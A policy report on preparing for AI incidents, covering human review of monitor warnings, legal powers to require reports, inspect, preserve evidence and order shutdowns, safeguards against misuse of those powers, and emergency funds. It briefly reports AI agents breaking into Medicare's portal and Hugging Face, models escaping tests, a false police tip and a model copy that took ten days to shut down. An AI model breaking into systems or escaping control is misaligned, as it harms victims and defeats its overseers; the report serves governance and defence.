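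Human checkers make mistakes too, and Anthropic is tightening its rules on when they may dismiss a warning from its monitors. A second person could also review every dismissal. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses one real problem in ten, and they err independently, both will wrongly dismiss one in a hundred.

Reviewing every dismissed warning a second time is practical when there are few warnings. In the earlier example, an AI model flags 1,410 transcripts and six of them are bad, so nearly all the dismissals are correct, and reviewing them again would take another 700 hours. A reserve could limit second reviews to the tenth of the warnings that would be most serious if true, which would take about 70 hours, or two days for four or five people.

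## Legal powers prepared in advance

Reviewers and computers are of little use if a developer can refuse to hand over its records, or if nobody outside the company knows about the incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in to tell the Australian government, and then emailed an inbox meant for the general public. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

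Responders may need six kinds of legal power. Five are the powers to require incident reports, inspect models and records, make companies preserve evidence, order a restriction or shutdown, and protect companies from punishment for sharing information. In a large emergency, responders may also need the power to commandeer machines or people. The table shows the main holders of these powers in early December 2026.

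| Power | Holder | Status | Trigger | Speed | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | European Commission | Law | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in |
| | California | Law | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold |
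| | New York and Illinois | Law from 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | Not yet in effect |
| | US Super Intelligence Force | Demand with no stated penalty | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Followed Anthropic's October disclosures |
| To inspect | European Commission | Law | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk | Deadline set case by case | Information requests by October 2026 |
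| To preserve evidence | Developers, on US agencies' advice | Voluntary | Control incident or near miss | During the response | Up to each company |
| To restrict or shut down | European Commission | Law | Urgent risk and an apparent breach of the AI Act | No fixed time | None reported |
| | Italy's data protection authority | Law | Suspected misuse of personal data | Two days in 2025 | ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 |
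| | A US agency | Proposed | Threat to national security | Soon after a 24-hour notice | None |
| To commandeer | US president | Law | National defence, broadly defined | Days | Only to demand information |
| | UK ministers | Law | Threat of serious damage | Hours to days | Never used |
| To share without penalty | US agencies | Recommendation | Voluntary report | Protection for 12 months | Since November 2026 |

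Recent AI lawmaking in the United States mostly concerns the first of these powers. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, warns that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets no deadline in hours or days, but a voluntary code of practice does. The code allows two days for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

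It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights, and the break-in arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that it isn't binding.

A separate duty requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national authorities (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The authorities then have seven days to act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. But an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main group of these systems now has until December 2027 to comply,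 so the duty probably won't help responders much before then.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual injury or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. State officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will set a shorter general deadline of 72 hours, with essentially the same definition.

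A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in 2026. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in two days after it made the connection. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its false police tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. GovAI wants governments to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered nearly all of that summer's incidents. This seems the more useful reform, but it would also produce far more reports and require people to read them.

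The White House has asked for more than any of these laws requires. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told AI companies to disclose and remedy incidents immediately. The demand followed Anthropic's report about the visa forms. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. Ten days earlier, at the launch of a voluntary industry accord, the vice president had praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

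The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build the reporting system and that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Large developers will probably comply anyway, since few want a quarrel with the White House, but small or foreign developers have less reason to.

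### Inspecting models and keeping evidence

The EU has the most detailed inspection powers. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers face fines if they ignore a request for information or answer it misleadingly.

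*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to the model's weights and the machines that host it, as well as any level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also specify a minimum access speed, and the developer must remove technical obstacles that would seriously hinder the evaluation. At OpenAI, a token limit slowed METR and Redwood Research's reading, and safety filters blocked some of it. An EU evaluator could insist on a solution to both problems in the first request.

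The Commission can draw up a standing list of independent experts and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreement with Anthropic would therefore count against METR. This is fair, but the rule could exclude some of the people who know most about these incidents, so the Commission should look for experts who have not worked for developers and train them before it needs them.

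It also needs staff of its own. In July the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Checking the flagged transcripts in the earlier example would take 44 people two days.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and by 9 October it had sent its first requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because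 it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. If they are right, the EU's strongest inspection powers do not cover the kind of incident that was most common in 2026.

Evidence can disappear before anyone settles that question. Under the joint US guidance of October, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, but the guidance is voluntary. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must keep. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its owner. Tracing would have directly helped Hugging Face, which knew for days that agents had attacked it but didn't know whose they were.

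A preservation order is probably the easiest power to justify. The developer has to store some data, but its service continues uninterrupted, and the government sees none of the data until somebody makes a separate request for it. An agency could reasonably issue an order on weak evidence, within an hour of a credible report.

California's approach depends on outsiders being able to check what companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to verify the results. The report concludes that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. At present a company decides whether its own incident meets the definition, and officials cannot challenge that decision if they never hear about the incident.

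### Ordering a restriction or shutdown

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The July regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests.

The Commission must also have initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. A developer that followed every rule could still have a dangerous failure, and the Commission might then have to search for a breach before it could act. Keeping a model off the market also does not stop an agent that is already out of control inside a test.

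Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, or about 44 days of European sales for a developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU. Obeying an order to withdraw a model from the EU for a week would cost such a developer much less than the maximum fine.

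A regulator that already has the legal power it needs can act within days, as Italy's data protection authority did in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them, and gave it 20 days to reply. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation.

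The authority could act within two days because it already had the legal power, the staff and experience of a similar case. In March 2023 it had issued an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. OpenAI wanted to return to the market, which gave the authority leverage that it lacked over DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores by the time of the order, but people who had already installed it could at first keep using it. The order also could not recall the model's weights, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. Its legal basis covered only personal data, so the authority could not have used it against a model that helped to design weapons, for example, unless the case also involved someone's data. Other regulators with fast powers have similar gaps, so a government should find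 out which AI incidents none of them could stop.

In the United States, shutdown powers designed for AI are still proposals. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the model and require every relevant developer to improve its security. Ortega modelled the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

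Under his proposal, a developer would write a structured argument before releasing a model that it does not threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This would cover failures nobody had listed, as a reserve requires, but if the developer cautiously made few specific claims, few events would count as incidents. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the test escapes of 2026.

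The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. This could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the bill is not designed to stop one within hours.

Britain is closer to having a suitable law. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was before the House of Lords in October. As introduced, it would require operators of essential services, large data centres and some technology suppliers to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and provide a fuller report within 72. Ministers could also direct these organisations to act against threats to national security. The bill does not single out AI developers. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to cover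 loss-of-control risks and near misses, but it had not yet committed to any change.

### Stretching older emergency laws

An American president who had to act tomorrow would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its national defence orders before other customers' orders, and the definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A president could use it to get chips from a cloud company. But the reserve of 100 chips in the earlier example would cost only $72,000 for ten days, so the government could usually rent them instead.

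The Act's power to demand information is more useful. In October 2023 President Biden ordered its use to require developers to report on the training and safety tests of their most powerful models. The Commerce Department collected some of this information, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any president can revoke an executive order in a day. Much of the Act itself also expires unless Congress renews it, so a planner should check its status before relying on it.

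The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president to block transactions in response to a threat largely from abroad. It might cover a foreign developer but would be poorly suited to an AI's escape from a San Francisco laboratory. In 2020 President Trump used the Act against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, and federal courts blocked both bans before they took full effect. The judge in the main TikTok case relied partly on the Act's exception for information, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also information. An older communications law lets the president close or take over wire networks during war or the threat of war, and radio stations and devices both then and in other national emergencies.

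Stretching a law also risks a long court case. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so. A government that seized a developer's data centre on an equally weak legal basis might get what it needed before losing in court, or the company's lawyers might stop it on the first day. Officials can't know which will happen until they try, and this is a good reason to write a clear and limited power into law beforehand.

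Fischer and Presta point out a related problem with US computer crime law, which requires proof that somebody intended to gain access without permission. When an agent breaks in on its own, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Victims would then have to seek compensation in other ways.

China has fewer gaps of this kind. Its Emergency Response Law covers emergencies from preparation to recovery and allows governments to requisition equipment and premises, with compensation. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas to monitor. Non-binding guidelines from September 2025 divide incidents involving AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity.

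Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and that the technical side of these rules needs much more work. The government could order a model offline, but officials would first have to recognise that it was dangerous, and severity levels are useful only if someone has agreed how to measure them. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what they will do at each threshold.

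### Reporting without punishment

A candid incident report helps other developers avoid the same failure, but it can also help a plaintiff prove what the company knew and when. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects this conflict to worsen as reports become more useful. Company lawyers will tend to recommend saying as little as possible.

The EU's voluntary code reduces the conflict slightly by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Super Intelligence Force went further in mid-November, urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, and its article gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so the details are uncertain. The article describes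 a sharp change from October, when the task force warned that it would not tolerate late notification.

The recommendation isn't a law, so an agency could ignore it, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or people who sue a developer. Twelve months is also short, since investigators may take half that time to establish what happened. A legal safe harbour would give companies more certainty, but GovAI's pilot of one is only a proposal.

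A safe harbour should protect the report but still allow punishment for the underlying conduct. If a company reports on the first day that its agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems, a regulator might agree not to use the report as evidence. The hospital should still be able to claim the cost of repairs. Otherwise a developer could avoid liability by reporting the incident, and victims would bear the losses so that others could be better informed.

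### Approval before the emergency

Powers prepared in advance can also give people permission to act. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that officials could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, health officials met test manufacturers and asked them to develop a test. The officials approved the first one eight days later.

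The United States also had an emergency procedure, and its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised the government's own test on the same day. But many laboratories couldn't get the test to work, because one part of it was faulty. Hospital laboratories could normally design and use their own tests without asking the FDA, but once the government declared an emergency, the FDA required them to apply for authorisation. It relaxed this rule on 29 February, 25 days after it authorised the faulty test. By then South Korea was testing about 10,000 people a day.

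Both countries had an emergency law, but South Korea used its law to bring in several manufacturers, while the American law made the United States depend on a single test. South Korea also had a strong laboratory network and recent experience with a similar disease, so nobody can say how much of its lead came from the approval rules.

The lesson for AI is a fairly direct inference. Before a government orders a developer to suspend a model, it should have agreed which tests the model must pass to return and who may run them. Several independent organisations should be able to run these tests. If the law let only one government laboratory approve a restart, a fault in that laboratory's test could keep a harmless medical service offline for weeks. A government should also check that its emergency rules don't accidentally forbid the work responders already do.

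### The danger of ready powers

Officials can also misuse a power that works. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) examined whether emergency provisions, which about nine in ten constitutions contain, help countries cope with disasters. They scored the provisions by how easily a government could declare an emergency and how much extra power it gained, then compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters, allowing for each disaster's severity.

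Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, although they had expected stronger powers to save lives. The association was stronger where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

This surprising result doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths. Countries whose constitutions give leaders sweeping powers may also have poorer building inspections or less honest officials, and statistical controls can only partly remove such differences. The explanation about pretexts is an interpretation of the pattern. Floods are also very different from escaped agents, and a constitutional power to suspend rights is much broader than a power to copy a company's logs. Still, the result is evidence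 against the assumption that more power means a better response.

A clearer case of abuse came late on 3 December 2024, when South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, accusing his political opponents of working against the state. Soldiers entered the parliament building. Members who got inside voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after he announced it, and he agreed to end it before dawn.

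An AI shutdown power would be attractive to a government that wanted to silence critics. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and officials could describe an unwelcome answer as a dangerous malfunction. They could also threaten one developer with a shutdown while favouring its competitor. Such threats might work without a formal order, so a court would have no order to review.

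Refusing to create the power doesn't remove this danger, because a government in a panic will look for an older law to stretch. Presidents ordered both the steel seizure and the TikTok ban without clear legal power to do so. The better argument for preparing a power is that legislators can write its limits while nobody is frightened. That argument holds only if the limits are good, so a legislature that would only agree to a vague power should probably wait.

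### Safeguards

The trigger for an order should depend on how much harm the order would do if it were mistaken. An order to preserve logs can have a broad trigger. Pausing one internal test needs somewhat more evidence, and closing a public service needs the most. In the earlier example, a 24-hour outage cost a developer $41 million in lost income, so a mistaken three-day shutdown would cost it $123 million, before counting any harm to its users. A law that uses one trigger for every order will be too strict for preserving logs or too loose for closing a public service.

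The law should also say what doesn't trigger these powers. A shutdown order could require evidence that a system is taking harmful actions outside its operator's control, and the opinions the system expresses wouldn't count as such evidence. This would leave out some real dangers, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, and ordinary consumer and health regulators would have to handle those.

Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad decision if renewal is hard. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept one about Iran in force since 1979. Congress can end an emergency, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a presidential veto.

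Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 puts strict limits on emergency powers. Ministers can make emergency regulations and seize property only if an event threatens serious damage and existing law isn't enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers preferred to pass a new law. They may have found the limits too inconvenient, or the new law may have suited them better.

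Seven days would be a long time in an AI incident that starts and ends over a weekend, but OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last copy of its model. A reasonable design might let a named official issue a three-day order and require a judge's approval for each two-week extension, so OpenAI's case would have needed one approval. The developer should be able to appeal immediately, though the order would stay in force during the appeal.

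Appeals need preparation too. Under the EU's July regulation, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined. That is reasonable for a penalty but much too slow for a shutdown. A judge who has to rule on a shutdown overnight will need technical advice from someone who works for neither the developer nor the agency, and that adviser may need permission to read confidential transcripts.

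The agency should report every order to the legislature within days and publish a version once the danger has passed. The report should include requests that companies obeyed without a formal order, since these are the easiest to abuse. It should state what the order cost and whether the danger was real. South Korea's parliament could act in 2024 because its members learned of martial law on live television and got into the building in time. A secret order to an AI company would give legislators no such warning, so at least a few of them need clearance to read it and a duty officer who will call them at night.

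## Emergency money

Emergency money covers bills that come due before anyone has settled who was at fault. For example, when a court or regulator suspends a hospital's AI system, the hospital has to pay nurses to do the system's work. Most of the money would go to contractors, computing power, replacement services and victims.

The table estimates the cost of responding to a fairly large incident. The first three rows use figures from the 2026 incidents and the earlier examples based on them, and the figures in the other rows are assumptions.

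| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Searching transcripts | 141,006, read by a model and checked by people | $113,000 |
| Rented chips | 100 for ten days | $72,000 |
| Close study of the worst runs | As much model access as METR used | $400,000 |
| Forensic contractors | Ten people for 30 days at $2,500 a day | $750,000 |
| Replacement services | 20 nurses at each of ten hospitals for two weeks, at $500 a day | $1.4 million |
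| Aid to victims | Five small companies at $200,000 each | $1 million |
| Total | | $3.7 million |

Nearly two-thirds of the money goes to hospitals and victims, so a fund that could pay only for technical work would miss most of the need. Aid to victims could also grow faster than any other item. If agents broke into 10,000 small companies, aid at the same rate would cost $2 billion. An ordinary emergency fund could not cover that, but it could pay the first bills while legislators voted on the rest.

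### Permission to spend

A developer that earns $30 billion a year takes in $3.7 million in just over an hour. In an emergency on a Sunday, it is more likely to lack someone on duty with the authority to sign a $750,000 contract than to lack the money. It could authorize the on-call incident lead to spend up to $250,000 and a named executive to spend up to $2 million. Setting those limits costs nothing and would probably help more than a separate account.

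In an emergency, a government needs both money and permission to spend it, and it can have one without the other. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, more than seven months later. The United States already had a Public Health Emergency Fund, but it held only about $57,000. Until Congress acted, officials moved money from other programmes, including the Ebola response.

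The US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund had money from the start, but the Department of Homeland Security could not commit the 2023 money until five business days after submitting a final plan for running the fund. This condition appears in OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2022), a public copy of a White House budget office record. Requiring a plan is reasonable, but an agency should submit it before an incident so that the wait doesn't delay the response.

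### What other financial buffers show

Economists have studied a much larger kind of reserve, a government's room to borrow and cut interest rates in a financial crisis. Norway entered its crisis of the early 1990s with interest rates near 10% and more assets than debts. It rescued its banks quickly, and output fell only briefly. Japan's interest rates were already at zero and its debt was among the highest in the world when its crisis became severe in 1997. Its response was weak, and growth stayed slow for years.

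Romer and Romer (2017), in *Why Some Times Are Different*, tested whether this pattern was general. They read the OECD's twice-yearly reports on 24 advanced economies from 1967 to 2012 and scored each country's financial distress from 0 to 15. To avoid bias, they finished scoring before looking at how the economies had performed. Using data from 1980 onwards, they estimated that over the five years after a crisis, output fell by less than 1% in countries that had room both to borrow and to cut interest rates, and by almost 10% in countries that had room for neither.

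Two years later, Romer and Romer (2019) extended the sample to 30 countries and the years 1980 to 2017 and examined why debt mattered, in *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*. Countries with less debt spent more or cut taxes more after a crisis, and suffered less. Controlling for interest rates, credit ratings and bailouts weakened the link between debt and the fiscal response only slightly, which suggests that lenders' refusal to finance indebted governments was not the main reason for it.

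The researchers also read reports written at the time about 22 severe crises. In roughly half the cases where governments turned to austerity, including Britain and Austria after 2008, policymakers' ideas influenced the decision more than any trouble with borrowing did. Some governments therefore had room to act but chose not to use it.

Low-debt countries may also have better officials or sounder banks, which could explain part of the difference. Romer and Romer measured debt before each crisis, which rules out the crisis as a cause of the debt but does not rule out these other explanations. Their results are weak evidence on whether an AI fund is necessary, since any rich government can borrow $3.7 million. They are more useful as evidence on buffer usability, meaning whether the holder of a reserve can and will draw on it when needed.

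US states save in good years through rainy-day funds, which held $62.4 billion in 2019, according to the Volcker Alliance's *Rainy Day Fund Strategies*. *Rainy Day Funds and State Government Savings* (Knight and Levinson, 1999) compared states with and without funds, and states before and after they adopted one. Each dollar deposited raised a state's total balances by a dollar, which suggests that the money was not simply what states would have saved anyway. The result held after Knight and Levinson allowed for differences in how inclined states were to save, but they could not rule out that states already planning to save had set up the funds.

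The evidence that these funds soften cuts is weaker. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Should Improve the Design of Their Rainy Day Funds* argues that drawing on savings in a recession preserves spending and reduces the need for immediate tax rises. Sobel and Holcombe (1996) found that in the recession of 1990 and 1991, merely having a fund did little to ease a state's budget crisis, but a rule requiring deposits helped. However, states with strict deposit rules may simply be more careful with money.

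A separate AI fund might therefore add to a government's emergency savings, especially if the law requires deposits. The comparison is weaker on how long the money would stay in the fund. Recessions come often enough for legislators to remember the last one, but a fund for serious AI incidents could go unused for years, and people would find other uses for the money.

An emergency reserve is less useful if its holders are reluctant to draw on it, as some banks have been. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold extra capital that they could use in a downturn to absorb losses and keep lending. In 2020 regulators encouraged banks to use it, but those close to drawing on it lent less instead. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay (2021) studied American banks' lending to small and medium-sized firms and found that these banks cut loan commitments by 1.4% more per quarter than other banks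 and were 4% more likely to end an existing lending relationship. Couaillier and colleagues found a similar pattern among European banks.

A bank that uses its buffer faces limits on dividends and may worry investors. It also doesn't know how soon regulators will want the capital back. Governments supported borrowers heavily in 2020, so the studies don't show what banks would have done in a crisis with larger losses. An AI fund has no shareholders, but its manager could be similarly reluctant to spend, for fear of a hostile audit or an empty account when the next incident comes. The rules should therefore establish in advance how the fund will be refilled, and that it is acceptable to spend money on an alarm that was reasonable but proved false.

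### Four emergency funds

The funds in the table differ most in who decides when to pay and in where the next deposit comes from.

| Fund | Trigger | Size | Speed | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Declaration of a significant cyber incident | $20 million a year, 2022 to 2026 | No sign of use by September 2025 | New money from Congress, or payments from other agencies |
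| US Public Health Emergency Fund | Public health emergency, or since 2019 a serious threat of one | About $57,000 in 2016 | Fast in law, if it has money | New money from Congress |
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Decision by WHO officials | Target of $100 million | Up to $500,000 within 24 hours | Voluntary donations |
| World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (insurance part) | Fixed conditions on deaths, spread and time | $196 million for Covid-19 | About 15 weeks | None after the payout; since closed |

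The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is the closest existing model for an AI fund. Congress created it in November 2021, after several large cyberattacks. Under the U.S. Code's *Cyber Response and Recovery Fund* section, it can pay for malware analysis, searches for intruders, replacement hardware and software, and contract staff. It can also pay for preparations such as standby contracts. It can support private companies as well as public bodies, and they do not always have to repay the money.

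These uses cover much of what the responders needed in summer 2026. A hacked company could get new machines and outside investigators if the Secretary of Homeland Security declared the incident significant. A few small break-ins probably would not qualify. Because the fund is for cyber incidents, it would also be hard to use after a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice.

The money apparently has not been spent. Each yearly instalment was $20 million, less $50,000 for the inspector general. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) includes the budget record of 30 September 2025, which shows the whole $19.95 million from 2022 carried into the new fiscal year. The records for the 2023 and 2024 instalments show the same. Another $19.95 million followed for 2026, the last year of the original funding, and all five instalments expire in 2028. If the 2025 instalment is also unspent,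 the fund holds just under $100 million, enough for about 27 responses like the one in the first table.

An unused emergency fund is not necessarily a failure, since there may have been no incident that required it. When declaring an incident, the Secretary must tell Congress why other resources are insufficient, and recipients must report how they used the money. These rules discourage trivial uses. But nobody has shown that the fund can get money to a hacked company within a week.

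The World Bank's facility had the opposite design. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the bank sold bonds to investors, who earned high interest and agreed to lose some of their money if a pandemic met fixed conditions. The conditions required that 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, that enough people had died, that the disease had spread to more than one country, and that cases were still growing. The bank confirmed a payout of $196 million for Covid-19 in mid-April 2020, about 15 weeks after China reported the first cases and 11 weeks after WHO declared an international emergency. The bank divided the money among 64 poor countries, about $3 million each.

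The problem had already appeared during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. More than 2,200 people died, but the insurance never paid because too few of the deaths were in a second country. A separate cash fund, which officials could release at their discretion, provided tens of millions of dollars. The insurance's strict conditions gave investors a risk they could price and kept officials from arguing over each payout, but they were badly suited to funding an early response.

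WHO's fund is small, but it releases money quickly because officials can act on incomplete evidence. However, it depends on donors to replace what it spends, and they may be least willing to give just after a large emergency, when other agencies are also asking for money.

### Choosing a trigger

A fund for AI incidents could pay automatically when an incident meets a written condition, or leave the decision to an official. Officials can't easily delay an automatic payment for political reasons, but a condition written this year may not fit next year's incident. There is also no agreed measure of how severe an AI incident is. A rule that released money only after 1,000 computers were hacked would have missed every break-in described earlier, and would not have counted the false police tip at all.

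An official with discretion over emergency money can handle surprises better if they are independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI evaluation centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If such a centre controlled an emergency fund, a hacked company might wonder whether its aid depended on which developer had caused the damage.

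The evidence that justifies a first payment can be fairly weak. Suppose a fund can pay $1 million now or wait five days for confirmation. If the incident is real, paying early prevents $1.5 million of damage. If it is a false alarm, the fund recovers half the money and loses $500,000. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real. Paying early is worthwhile if

1.5*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 25%. This is the same balance of two errors as in the newsvendor rule. A fund that waited until officials were 90% sure would be acting as if a false alarm were nine times as costly as the damage from delay.

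A mixture of rules would probably work best. In one possible design, a duty officer could release up to $500,000 within 24 hours, as WHO can, once a victim provided basic evidence that an AI agent had entered its systems. The agency's head could release up to $10 million within three days, and larger sums would need a legislative vote. The duty officer should not have to wait for a developer to admit responsibility, because Hugging Face spent more than a week not knowing whose agents had attacked it.

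According to the Tax Foundation, governors or agency officials can withdraw money from state funds without a new vote in 24 states, and legislatures can withdraw it in 33. Seven states allow both. An AI fund could do the same, so that a legislature could still release money if an agency refused to call an event an emergency.

### Cash, credit and refills

A company that keeps $50 million in cash gives up $3 million a year if cash earns 4% and its projects would return 10%. It could instead pay a bank perhaps 0.3% a year, or $150,000, to keep a $50 million credit line open. But the contract may let the bank refuse to lend after a serious setback, and a major AI incident could easily count as one. A developer should keep enough cash for the first few weeks and check that clause before relying on credit for the rest.

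The calculation is different for the US government, which borrows appropriated money only when an agency spends it. A $100 million fund that nobody uses costs taxpayers almost nothing in interest. Its main drawback is political, because it takes up room in the budget that legislators could have given to something else. Poorer countries may need a credit line from abroad. The World Bank offers one that a government can draw on after it declares an emergency.

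If the fund refills slowly, it may be empty when the next incident happens. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, on average once a year, and the first one empties the fund. If the fund takes nine months to refill, the chance of another incident before then is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. If it takes one month, the chance falls to 8%. The incidents of 2026 came in bursts, which would make a slow refill even riskier.

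Some states add money to their rainy-day funds by formula. In 2021 Tennessee deposited 10% of its revenue growth, and Maryland deposited part of the amount by which revenue from a volatile type of income tax exceeded its ten-year average, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Budget Surpluses Push States’ Financial Reserves to All-Time Highs* (2022). The Center for American Progress (2016) recommended that withdrawals also depend on economic conditions, such as unemployment or falling revenue.

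Such formulas suit states, which save in booms and spend in recessions. AI incidents can happen in either, so an AI fund's deposits should depend on its withdrawals instead. If the fund falls below its target, a standing law could transfer the difference within 30 days, up to a yearly limit. Legislators would set the limit beforehand and would not have to vote after each incident.

A rule that makes agencies repay the money they draw is more doubtful. Eight states require repayment to their main rainy-day fund, and four of those require some or all of it in the next fiscal year. Repayment protects the fund's balance, but it could make an agency hesitate to use the fund if the money would come out of its ordinary budget. Agencies should not have to repay money they spent on a reasonable response, and the developer responsible for the incident is a better source of repayment.

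### Who should pay

Taxpayers are the simplest source of the first deposit because a government can provide the money before designing a levy or finding an insurer. They also benefit when responders protect hospitals and public services. But taxpayers would then pay for risks that developers take for profit, and legislators could cut the fund in any year with few incidents.

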